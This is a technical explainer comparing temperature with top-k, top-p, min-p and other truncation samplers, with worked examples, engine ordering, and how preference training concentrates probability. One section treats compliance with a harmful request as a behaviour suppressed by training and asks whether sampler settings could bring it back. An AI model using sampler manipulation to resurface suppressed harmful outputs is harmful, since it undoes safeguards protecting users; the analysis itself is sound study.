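# Top-k and Nucleus Sampling Compared with Raising Temperature in Preference-Trained Language Models

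## How a language model picks its next token, and what preference training changes

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A much simpler procedure, the sampler, then picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

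Samplers have settings that a user or developer can change without retraining the model. The best known is temperature, which makes the whole distribution flatter or sharper. Top-k and top-p (nucleus) sampling discard the least probable tokens and draw from the rest. All three settings are older than today's chat assistants, which, unlike earlier models, have been trained towards answers that people prefer. This training affects how each setting works because it makes some answers far more probable and others far less.

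### From scores to a token

Take the prompt "For breakfast I had a bowl of". The model's raw output is one number per token, the token's logit. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that the vocabulary has only four tokens, with the invented logits in the table below. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

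| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 4 | 87.9% | 70.4% | 53.2% |
| porridge | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 32.3% |
| soup | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| gravel | −2 | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Changing the temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Two tokens whose logits differ by $d$ have probabilities in the ratio $\exp(d/T)$, so "cereal" is about 400 times as probable as "gravel" at T = 1 but only about 20 times as probable at T = 2. No token gets a probability of zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

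Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "cereal", every time anyone runs the prompt. Plain sampling draws at random from the full distribution, so at T = 1 it gives "porridge" about one time in four and "gravel" about one time in 570. (Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable *text*. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a likely first word can lead into an unlikely sentence. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, treats greedy decoding as a cheap approximation to a search that would otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the text.)

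Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. For the breakfast prompt, this is about 1.5 at T = 0.5, 2.1 at T = 1 and 2.9 at T = 2. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the same quantity, averaged over the length of an answer, to measure how many options a model effectively has as it writes.

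A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them are very unlikely, like "gravel". These tokens form the tail. Each has little chance of being picked, but their probabilities add up. If 50,000 tokens each had a probability of one in a million, plain sampling would pick a tail token at 5% of steps, or about ten times in a 200-token passage. Each of those tokens then becomes part of the text that the model has to continue.

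### Why samplers began to cut the tail

Samplers that cut the tail were developed for base models, which are trained only to predict text, with no instruction or preference training. The usual reference for top-k is *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), in which Fan, Lewis and Dauphin trained a model on about 300,000 stories and writing prompts from a Reddit forum. They found that beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, tended to produce short, generic sentences and stock phrases from the training text. Sampling from the model's full distribution occasionally picked a very unlikely word, which could also make the text after it worse because the model had not seen such mistakes in training. As a compromise, they drew each word from the 10 most probable candidates.

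A year later, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured both faults in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents, and collected 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the goal of maximising probability causes the problem. People avoid stating the obvious, so good prose often uses words that a model rates as fairly improbable.

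Plain sampling erred the other way. One of its passages, on stranded whales, reported a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under the model (a perplexity of 12 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of one in twelve). Human text scored 12.38 and plain sampling 22.73. The team proposed top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.95 it scored 13.13. Top-k with k = 640 scored 13.82, nearly as close to human text, so perplexity alone does not justify choosing top-p over top-k. The team also based their argument for top-p on human ratings and on the fact that a fixed k is too large at some steps and too small at others.

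"Degenerate" is still used for output that has broken down into repetition or incoherence. The simplest explanation for why the low-probability tail is so unreliable is the one in the Columbia notes, that it is hard to estimate the probability of something that almost never happens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero *true* probability, meaning that it could really occur in that position. This guarantee is fairly modest, since many bad continuations could also occur, but it explains why such a crude rule helps. The paper also traces part of the error to the "softmax bottleneck", the fact that a model's last layer has too few dimensions to express every possible distribution over a large vocabulary.

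GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so none of this establishes how bad the tail of unlikely tokens is in a current model. According to Columbia University's notes, plain sampling needs less correction as models get stronger and their training text gets cleaner.

### What preference training changes

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had instruction and preference training, replies in two sentences that name Bush as president and give the dates of his two terms.

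Developers turn a base model into a preference-trained one in stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses comparisons, in which a person (or, often now, another model) sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. People call the result an aligned model, a term that describes its training and doesn't imply that its values are right.

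Reward cannot be the whole objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model which maximised reward and nothing else would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

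$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a whole answer, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when $\pi$ favours answers that are improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

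This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does it with a Lagrange multiplier). Fix the prompt and imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the marginal gain $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

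$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

The factor can be enormous. Let $\beta$ = 0.1 and let two answers to a harmful request, one that complies and one that refuses, differ in reward by 1 in favour of the refusal. Training to the optimum multiplies the probability of complying, relative to refusing, by $e^{-10}$, about 0.000045. If the reference model gave the two answers equal odds, the optimal model complies roughly once for every 22,000 refusals. And a gap of 1 is not a large one. RLHF and DPO commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which a reward gap of 1 means that people pick the better answer in about 73% of comparisons. A preference that more than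 a quarter of the judgments go against turns into odds of 22,000 to 1. (With $\beta$ = 1 the same gap would only cut the relative probability to 37%, so a great deal hangs on $\beta$.)

Complying has become rare, but it is still possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every option a nonzero probability, so does the optimum. An actual network also gives every option a nonzero probability, even if its training got nowhere near the optimum, because its probabilities come from a softmax. Complying is therefore a suppressed behaviour, meaning one that the base model would show but that preference training has made improbable.

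The same paper presents its result as a guarantee against mode collapse, the narrowing of a model onto a few answers. That seems too strong, because an answer with odds of one in 22,000 has a nonzero probability but hardly any user will ever see it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues instead that under common settings, such as a small $\beta$, the optimum itself concentrates probability on a few answers, so a model can lose variety because training worked as specified. In practice, aligned models have far fewer plausible next steps than base models, by a factor of two to five in the Llama models that Yang and colleagues measured.

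Real training only approximates this optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training can only get near it. The reward is also a learned approximation of what people want. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, though by less, which the formula would not lead one to expect. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to behaviours that the training data never covered. The $e^{-10}$ is therefore a guide to how strongly a modest preference can act, but how rare a behaviour has become in a particular model has to be measured.

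The reward applies to whole answers, but a sampler chooses one token at a time, using only the trained model's probabilities. If training has concentrated those probabilities on a few answers, can a different sampler restore the variety? A temperature above 1 makes improbable tokens more likely relative to probable ones. At T = 2, for example, a probability ratio of $e^{-10}$ between two tokens becomes $e^{-5}$, or about 1 in 150. Does raising the temperature also bring back the behaviours that training suppressed?

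## Raising temperature flattens the distribution; top-k and top-p cut its tail

Cutting the tail, as top-k and top-p do, is called truncation. The differences between truncation and raising the temperature are mostly arithmetic and hold for any model, so one invented distribution is enough to show them. Suppose that at some step a model gives token A a probability of 0.90, token B 0.06, and each of 400 tail tokens 0.0001, so the tail totals 0.04.

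### The two algorithms

Top-k and top-p share the same four steps:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Cut the list at some point. Call the tokens above the cut $S$.
3. Divide each kept probability by the retained mass $Z$, the sum of the kept probabilities, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Draw one token from the result.

In symbols, the new probability of token $i$ is

$$q_i = \begin{cases} p_i/Z & i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{j \in S} p_j$$

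The samplers differ only at step 2. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Top-p adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable token, and cuts after the token that makes the total reach or exceed p.

With k = 40, top-k keeps A, B and 38 of the tail tokens, chosen arbitrarily because the tail tokens are all tied. With p = 0.95, top-p keeps A and B, since A alone has probability 0.90 and adding B brings the total to 0.96. Dividing by Z = 0.96 gives A 0.9375 and B 0.0625. With p = 0.8, top-p keeps only A, so the step becomes greedy.

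Raising the temperature to 1.5 instead increases the tail's total probability from 0.04 to 0.443. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Before rescaling, this changes A from 0.90 to 0.932, B from 0.06 to 0.153, and each of the 400 tail tokens from 0.0001 to 0.00215. The tail tokens then total about 0.86, almost as much as A. After rescaling, A has 0.479 and B has 0.079.

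| Setting | Tokens left | A | B | Whole tail | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, plain sampling | 402 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 1.9 |
| T = 1, top-k 40 | 40 | 0.934 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 2 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1.3 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 1.5, plain sampling | 402 | 0.479 | 0.079 | 0.443 | 35.3 |

The last column is the effective number of choices, $e$ to the power of the entropy. Raising the temperature increases it from about 2 to about 35, and nearly all of the increase comes from the tail. B, the only serious alternative to A, gains less than two percentage points of probability.

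### Ratios, factors and entropy

Top-k and top-p divide the probabilities of all the tokens they keep by the same Z, so the ratios between those tokens don't change. Token A is 15 times as probable as B, and it remains so after any cut that keeps both. Temperature turns a ratio $r$ into $r^{1/T}$. At T = 1.5, the ratio of A to B falls from 15 to 6.1, and the ratio of A to a single tail token falls from 9,000 to 433. Raising the temperature shrinks larger ratios by a larger factor, so the least probable tokens gain the most relative to their original probabilities.

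The division also limits how much a kept token can gain. Every survivor grows by the same factor, 1/Z. Under top-p the retained mass is at least p, so the factor is at most 1/p, or 1.053 for p = 0.95. B could therefore never have risen above 0.0632, and in fact it rises to 0.0625. Temperature multiplies each token by a different factor,

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T-1}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

which for T above 1 is larger the less probable the token. At T = 1.5 it comes to 0.53 for A, 1.3 for B and 11 for each tail token.

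The value of k alone does not limit how much top-k scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, k = 40 keeps 4% of the total probability and multiplies each kept token's probability by 25. Holtzman and colleagues point out that this scaling factor "can vary wildly" from step to step under top-k, while under top-p it stays close to 1.

These factors multiply over a text. If top-p 0.95 keeps every token of a 200-token text, the text becomes at most $(1/0.95)^{200} \approx 28{,}500$ times as probable as under plain sampling. It reaches this maximum only if the retained mass is exactly 0.95 at all 200 steps. A text that contains even one discarded token has probability zero.

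At T = 1, cutting the tail never raises the entropy of a step. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from token $j$ to a token $i$ that is at least as probable changes the entropy by about $\varepsilon \log(p_j/p_i)$, which is zero or negative. A top-k or top-p cut is equivalent to a series of such moves from discarded tokens to kept ones. The cut distribution therefore *majorises* the original, meaning that for every $m$, its $m$ most probable tokens together hold at least as much probability as the original's $m$ most probable tokens.

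This depends on cutting the least likely tokens. If a rule discarded A instead, B would have probability 0.6 and the tail 0.4, and the effective number of choices would rise from 1.9 to 21.5. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes one such rule, typical decoding, which drops tokens that are too predictable as well as tokens that are too surprising.

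Raising the temperature, by contrast, can never lower the entropy of a step. Writing $z$ for the logits and differentiating the entropy with respect to T gives

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_T(z)}{T^3}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_T(z)$ is the variance of the logits under the distribution at temperature T. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when all the logits are equal and the distribution is already flat.

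Comparisons of truncation with temperature do not always cover temperatures above 1. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) found that top-k, top-p and temperature sampling performed about equally well. It identified three properties they share: they reduce entropy, preserve the order of the tokens' probabilities, and roughly preserve the relative sizes of those probabilities. Temperature reduces entropy only when T is below 1, so the finding is weak evidence about how truncation compares with temperatures above 1, which flatten the distribution.

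### One step and a whole text

The entropy results apply to single steps and do not carry over to complete texts. The entropy over complete texts is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the texts the sampler generates. Changing the sampler changes both the entropy at each step and how often each text is generated.

Both results can reverse. Suppose the first token of an answer starts either an open-ended reply (probability 0.75), whose next token is one of 100 equally likely words, or a stock reply (probability 0.25) with no further choices. Under plain sampling at T = 1, the effective number of different texts is 55. Top-p with p = 0.7 raises this number to 70, because it discards the stock reply and keeps 70 of the 100 words. Plain sampling at T = 1.5 lowers it to 42, because it produces the stock reply more often and cannot flatten the already uniform distribution over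 the 100 words.

I invented the numbers to make the reversal visible, and they are not evidence that it is common. But anyone who wants to know whether a setting makes a model's answers more varied has to sample whole answers and count. Hewitt and colleagues similarly write in their limitations section that they believe it would be very difficult to work out which kinds of text a truncation sampler rules out over a whole sequence. They also warn that taking probability from the least likely words risks stopping a model from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

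### The order of temperature and truncation

Many people use both settings at once, for example T = 1.5 with top-p 0.95. The result then depends on which comes first.

A kept token's final probability is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$ whether temperature is applied before or after the cut, so the order can only affect which tokens are kept. Top-k selects tokens by rank, which temperature never changes, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature and in either order. Top-p uses a running total of probabilities, which temperature does change, so the tokens it keeps can depend on the order.

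| Setting | Tail tokens kept | A | B | Whole tail | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5, then top-p 0.95 | 355 | 0.504 | 0.083 | 0.413 | 28.3 |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 1.5 | 0 | 0.859 | 0.141 | 0 | 1.5 |
| T = 1.5 and top-k 40, either order | 38 | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 2.4 |

A temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95 give different results depending on which is applied first. If temperature comes first, A and B together hold only 0.56 of the probability, so top-p keeps 355 of the 400 tail tokens to reach 0.95. The sampler then picks a tail token at 41% of steps like this one. If top-p comes first, A and B still hold 0.96, so top-p removes the whole tail. Temperature then flattens the distribution between A and B, but no temperature, however high, can bring back a tail token.

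Below T = 1 the effect runs the other way. At T = 0.7, temperature lifts A to 0.979, so a top-p of 0.95 applied afterwards keeps A alone. Applied beforehand, it keeps B too, and B ends up with a probability of about 2%. Temperature first is thus the more permissive order above 1 and the stricter one below it. (If B happens to open an answer that preference training has made rare, the order decides whether that answer can appear at all.)

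Popular inference engines, the programs that run trained models, apply temperature and the cut-offs in different orders. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models to many users, lists temperature first, then min-p (which sets its cut-off relative to the top token), then top-k and top-p. The mistral.rs documentation page *Sampling parameters* also puts temperature first, followed by top-k and then by top-p or min-p. In llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, temperature comes last by default, after top-k, top-p and min-p. The manual page for its server program, Debian's *llama-server*, lists this sequence and an option for changing it.

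The same manual lists defaults of temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, so someone who changes only the temperature in llama.cpp still applies the other three cuts. In the worked example, raising the temperature to 1.5 with the other defaults in place gives A a probability of 0.859 and B 0.141, with no tail. Using the same temperature and top-p in vLLM, with no other cut, keeps 355 tail tokens. A report that "the model stayed coherent at T = 1.5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the engine and the full list of samplers.

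The order of two truncation samplers can also matter, as Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* notes for samplers in general. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, top-p 0.95 followed by top-k 40 leaves 40 tokens. The reverse order leaves 38 if top-p uses the rescaled probabilities. This difference is much smaller than the one temperature makes.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, applied top-p and min-p both before and after temperature on small instruction-tuned models, using 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, grade-school mathematics and ten-option multiple choice. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main experiment. At 1.3, the order could matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B, the most temperature-sensitive of the seven, answered 7% of the multiple-choice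 questions correctly under plain sampling, 16% with top-p applied after temperature, and 37.5% with top-p applied before it. This matches the arithmetic, since top-p removes more of the tail when applied before temperature flattens the distribution.

On Hermes-3-8B at T = 0.7, top-p scored 54.7% when applied before the temperature and 41.3% when applied after. A cleaner tail can't explain the higher score, because at 0.7 the earlier cut is more permissive. La Rosa compared samplers with plain sampling 72 times on the three models added later, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Applying top-p first on Hermes gave the largest gain over plain sampling, and the other 71 differences stayed within 8 points. The test had 50 questions, so I would attribute this gain to chance until someone repeats the result.

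### Why cutting the tail helps at all

Truncating the tail makes sense only if the model's tail probabilities are systematically wrong. A perfect model would give each token its true probability, so cutting any tokens would only make the output less faithful.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that training itself puts the error there. During training, a model incurs a loss of $-\log p$ on each word that actually comes next, and this loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A model that ruled out a word and then met it would pay an enormous price, so training favours a model that hedges by giving every word a little probability. They describe the result as a mixture:

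$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda\, P_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)\, Q$$

A language model's next-word distribution can be seen as a mixture, $\lambda P_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)Q$, where $P_{\text{true}}$ is the real distribution of next words, $Q$ is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Smoothing is sensible for scoring text that someone else wrote, but harmful for writing text, because the sampler occasionally draws from $Q$. In this view truncation is "desmoothing", which is meant to keep the words to which the true distribution gives some probability and discard the others.

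The worked example fits this description if we suppose that A and B are the only real continuations and that the tail is pure smoothing, with $\lambda$ = 0.96. (Strictly, $Q$ would also add a trace to A and B.) Top-p 0.95 then recovers the true distribution, 0.9375 and 0.0625, exactly. No temperature can do so. T = 1.5 increases the smoothing from 4% of the distribution to 44%. T = 0.7 shrinks it to less than 0.1% but raises the ratio of A to B from 15 to 48, which leaves B, also a good continuation, with only about 2% of the probability. A well-placed cut removes the tail without this loss of variety among the good tokens.

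Hewitt's team illustrate the damage with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. Without smoothing, the model produces text that makes sense locally. When its predictions are mixed with a uniform distribution, it produces nonsense as soon as it draws one word from outside its counts, because the new four-word history never occurred in training and the model can only draw from the uniform distribution. A neural network generalises far better than a table of counts, so its collapse may be less abrupt.

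The mixture is an idealisation, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. The paper also assumes that smoothing is weaker where the true distribution is flatter, and calls this probably its most tenuous assumption. The theorem of Finlayson and colleagues needs no assumption about how the error is spread. If the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than $\delta$, each token that could really occur keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Together these tokens have a probability of at least $e^{-\delta}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for any token that could not occur. A sampler that discards every token with a probability at or below $1 - e^{-\delta}$ therefore discards every impossible token.

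The two accounts give very different cut-offs. With $\lambda$ = 0.8, a value that Hewitt's team mention, and a vocabulary of 50,000, smoothing can give a token a probability of only about four in a million, so any token well above that must have a nonzero true probability. In Finlayson's version, a model that never gives a token less than 95% of its true probability ($\delta$ of about 0.05) still needs a threshold of 5%, because in the worst case all the misplaced probability could sit on a single token. That threshold would discard many good tokens. Common practice lies somewhere between the two, at a point that neither theory determines.

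Both accounts also concern models trained to match a body of text. Preference training lowers the probability of some tokens for reasons unrelated to smoothing, and a rule that uses only probabilities cannot separate incoherent continuations from coherent ones that people disliked.

### Where fixed values of k and p go wrong

If the desmoothing account is roughly right, a good truncation rule should never discard a token with substantial probability, and when every token has a low probability, it should discard only those that are low compared with the rest. Top-k and top-p each break at least one of these conditions.

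Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, but the number of good continuations varies enormously. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set holding the vast majority of the probability tended to range from one token to about a thousand. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, a fixed k is too wide. In the worked example, top-k 40 keeps 38 unwanted tail tokens, and the division by Z makes each of them slightly more probable. At T = 1 this hardly matters, because the 38 together account for 0.4% of draws. At T = 1.5 they account for 7%, or about one step in fourteen. When many continuations are good, the same k is too narrow. Top-k 40 allows only 40 next words after the single word "The", while top-p applied to GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand, according to Hewitt and colleagues.

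Top-p adjusts to such differences, but it works poorly on flat distributions because it must keep adding tokens until their total probability reaches p, however poor those tokens are. Suppose that 20 good words have a probability of 0.04 each and 2,000 junk tokens have 0.0001 each. The good words add up to 0.80, so top-p 0.95 also keeps 1,500 junk tokens to supply the remaining 0.15. The sampler then picks junk at 16% of such steps, only slightly less than the 20% under plain sampling. Top-k 40 would keep just 20 junk tokens and pick one at about 0.2% of steps. Applying a high temperature before top-p creates this situation by flattening a peaked distribution.

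On peaked distributions, top-p makes the opposite mistake. It can discard a token with a probability of almost 1 − p only because the more probable tokens already add up to p. At the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p 0.95 removes every other continuation. After "My name", it allows only "is" and discards "was" and "'s". In the worked example, p = 0.95 keeps B but p = 0.8 removes it, although B is 600 times as probable as any tail token.

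Hewitt and colleagues suspected that this over-cutting makes models repeat themselves, since the repeating word is often the only one left to choose. To test this, they took the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens of each another five times, and had GPT-2 models continue the text. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with top-p, compared with 23% with a probability threshold, which keeps any token above a small fixed value. The test was designed to provoke repetition, and the models are old, but the gap appeared at all four model sizes.

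Over-cutting can be useful for some tasks. When the same team gave GPT-2 a list of countries and their capitals to continue, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while the more permissive rules also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They concluded that top-p may be the better choice for answering questions. Whether B in the worked example is a good alternative or a mistake depends on the task, which can't be inferred from the probabilities.

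Preference-trained models have narrower distributions, so the peaked case is probably more common for them. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) observe that only a few of such a model's tokens remain after truncation at each step. They represent the possible answers as a tree that branches only where at least two tokens remain. If A has a probability of 0.97 rather than 0.90, top-p 0.95 keeps only A, so the tree doesn't branch. Changing the temperature afterwards has no effect, because A then has a probability of 1 at every temperature.

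## Cut-offs that adapt to the distribution: min-p and later rules

Most rules introduced after top-k and top-p use a cut-off that depends on the shape of each distribution, instead of a fixed number of tokens or a fixed total probability. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, count roughly a dozen truncation rules in use. The table lists the main adaptive ones and applies each to the A/B/tail distribution at a temperature of 1.5, where A has a probability of 0.479, B has 0.079 and each of the 400 tail tokens has 0.0011. In the formulas, $H$ is the entropy of the distribution at that step, $z$ is the vector of logits and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation over the whole vocabulary.

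| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Left after T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | $p_i \ge \varepsilon$ | A, B, all 400 tail tokens |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | $p_i \ge \min(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-H})$ | A, B, all 400 tail tokens |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | those with $-\log p_i$ closest to $H$, until they total τ | A, B, 355 tail tokens |
| Min-p, 0.05 | $p_i \ge 0.05\,p_{\max}$ | A, B |
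| Top-nσ, n = 1 | $z_i \ge z_{\max} - n\sigma$ | A |
| p-less | cut-off computed from the collision entropy, $-\log\sum p_i^2$ | A, with $\sum p_i^2$ as the threshold |
| Min-k | those above the steepest rank-weighted drop in the logits | A, B |

### Rules based on probability and entropy

Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues used in their repetition test, keeps only words whose probability is above a fixed threshold, ε. It addresses top-p's tendency to cut too many words. After "Donald", any name above the threshold stays available even though "Trump" has a probability of 0.96. The rule fails when probability is spread over many words. If 2,000 next words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0005, so ε = 0.0009 would discard them all, and the software would have to keep one anyway.

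Eta sampling, from the same team, lowers the threshold when the entropy is high. For the 2,000 words, $e^{-H}$ is 1/2,000 and the threshold falls to 0.000015, so every word stays. The lower threshold applies only when the effective number of choices exceeds $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, about 33 here. Neither rule works well when a high temperature is applied first. In the worked example, T = 1.5 raises the probability of every tail token above both thresholds, so neither rule removes any of the tail.

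Locally typical sampling is meant to avoid text that is too predictable or too surprising. It ranks tokens by how close their surprisal, $-\log p$, is to the entropy, which is the average surprisal, and adds tokens in that order until their total probability reaches τ. This can exclude the most probable token. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09. The two less probable tokens have a surprisal of 1.20, which is closer to the entropy than the top token's 0.92, so τ = 0.6 keeps only those two. Khanbayov and Kurban found that with τ = 0.2, the rule dropped the top token at 8.8% of about 2.8 million steps.

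The p-less rule is designed to remove the need to choose a setting. It uses the collision entropy, which is the negative logarithm of $\sum p_i^2$. This sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same token. If the sum itself is the threshold, the top token always survives, because the sum can't exceed $p_{\max}$. But this threshold is strict: in the worked example it is 0.81 at T = 1 and 0.24 at T = 1.5, so the rule excludes B at both temperatures, although B is a serious alternative.

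### Min-p

Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction, $p_{\text{base}}$, of the top token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues recommend a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.05 to 0.1 in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024). In the worked example after T = 1.5, a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.05 × 0.479 = 0.024. Only A and B meet the threshold, whereas top-p 0.95 at the same point kept 355 tail tokens.

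The fault that min-p targets is the way top-p fills its quota from the tail when the distribution is flat. Take the earlier case of 20 good words at 0.04 each and 2,000 junk tokens at 0.0001. Min-p 0.05 puts the threshold at 0.002 and removes all the junk, of which top-p 0.95 kept 1,500 tokens. (The idea is older than the name. Nguyen and colleagues note that contrastive decoding, a method that compares a strong model with a weak one, already used the same threshold as one of its parts.)

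Min-p does not help when the distribution is peaked. If the top token has a probability above $1/(1+p_{\text{base}})$, the combined probability of all other tokens is below the threshold, so the step becomes greedy. For $p_{\text{base}}$ = 0.05 this happens above 0.952, which is almost the same point at which top-p 0.95 becomes greedy. For example, both rules allow only "Trump" after "Donald".

Min-p also does not guarantee that the tokens it keeps hold much of the probability. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.2 and eighty others have 0.01 each. With $p_{\text{base}}$ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.02, so min-p discards 80% of the probability and always picks the top token, even though the distribution is quite spread out. Nguyen and colleagues give a milder example with leading probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, where top-p 0.9 keeps three tokens while min-p 0.1 keeps one.

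When temperature comes first, the set that min-p keeps grows with it. A token survives if its heated probability is at least $p_{\text{base}}$ times the heated probability of the top token. Undoing the heating turns this into a condition on the original probabilities:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ \ge\ p_{\text{base}}^{\,T}$$

Min-p raises the temperature at which tail tokens return, but it does not exclude them at every temperature. For $p_{\text{base}}$ = 0.05, the required ratio is 0.05 at T = 1, 0.011 at T = 1.5 and 0.000125 at T = 3. Each tail token in the worked example has a ratio of 1 to 9,000, or 0.000111, so min-p still narrowly excludes the tail at T = 3. At T = 3.1 all 400 tail tokens pass the cut-off, and the sampler picks one of them at 94% of such steps.

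### Rules that keep the same tokens at every temperature

Dividing all the logits by T preserves their order and divides every gap between them by T. A rule therefore keeps the same tokens at every temperature if it depends only on the order of the logits or the relative sizes of the gaps. Top-k meets this condition because it uses only the order. Top-nσ also meets it because it keeps tokens within n standard deviations of the top logit, and the standard deviation is divided by T too. The tokens min-p keeps can change with temperature because it compares each token's gap from the top logit with a fixed number, $\log(1/p_{\text{base}})$. The same is true of the other rules in the first half of the table, which compare probabilities, or sums of them, that temperature changes unevenly.

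(The difference matters only in engines that apply temperature before the cut.)

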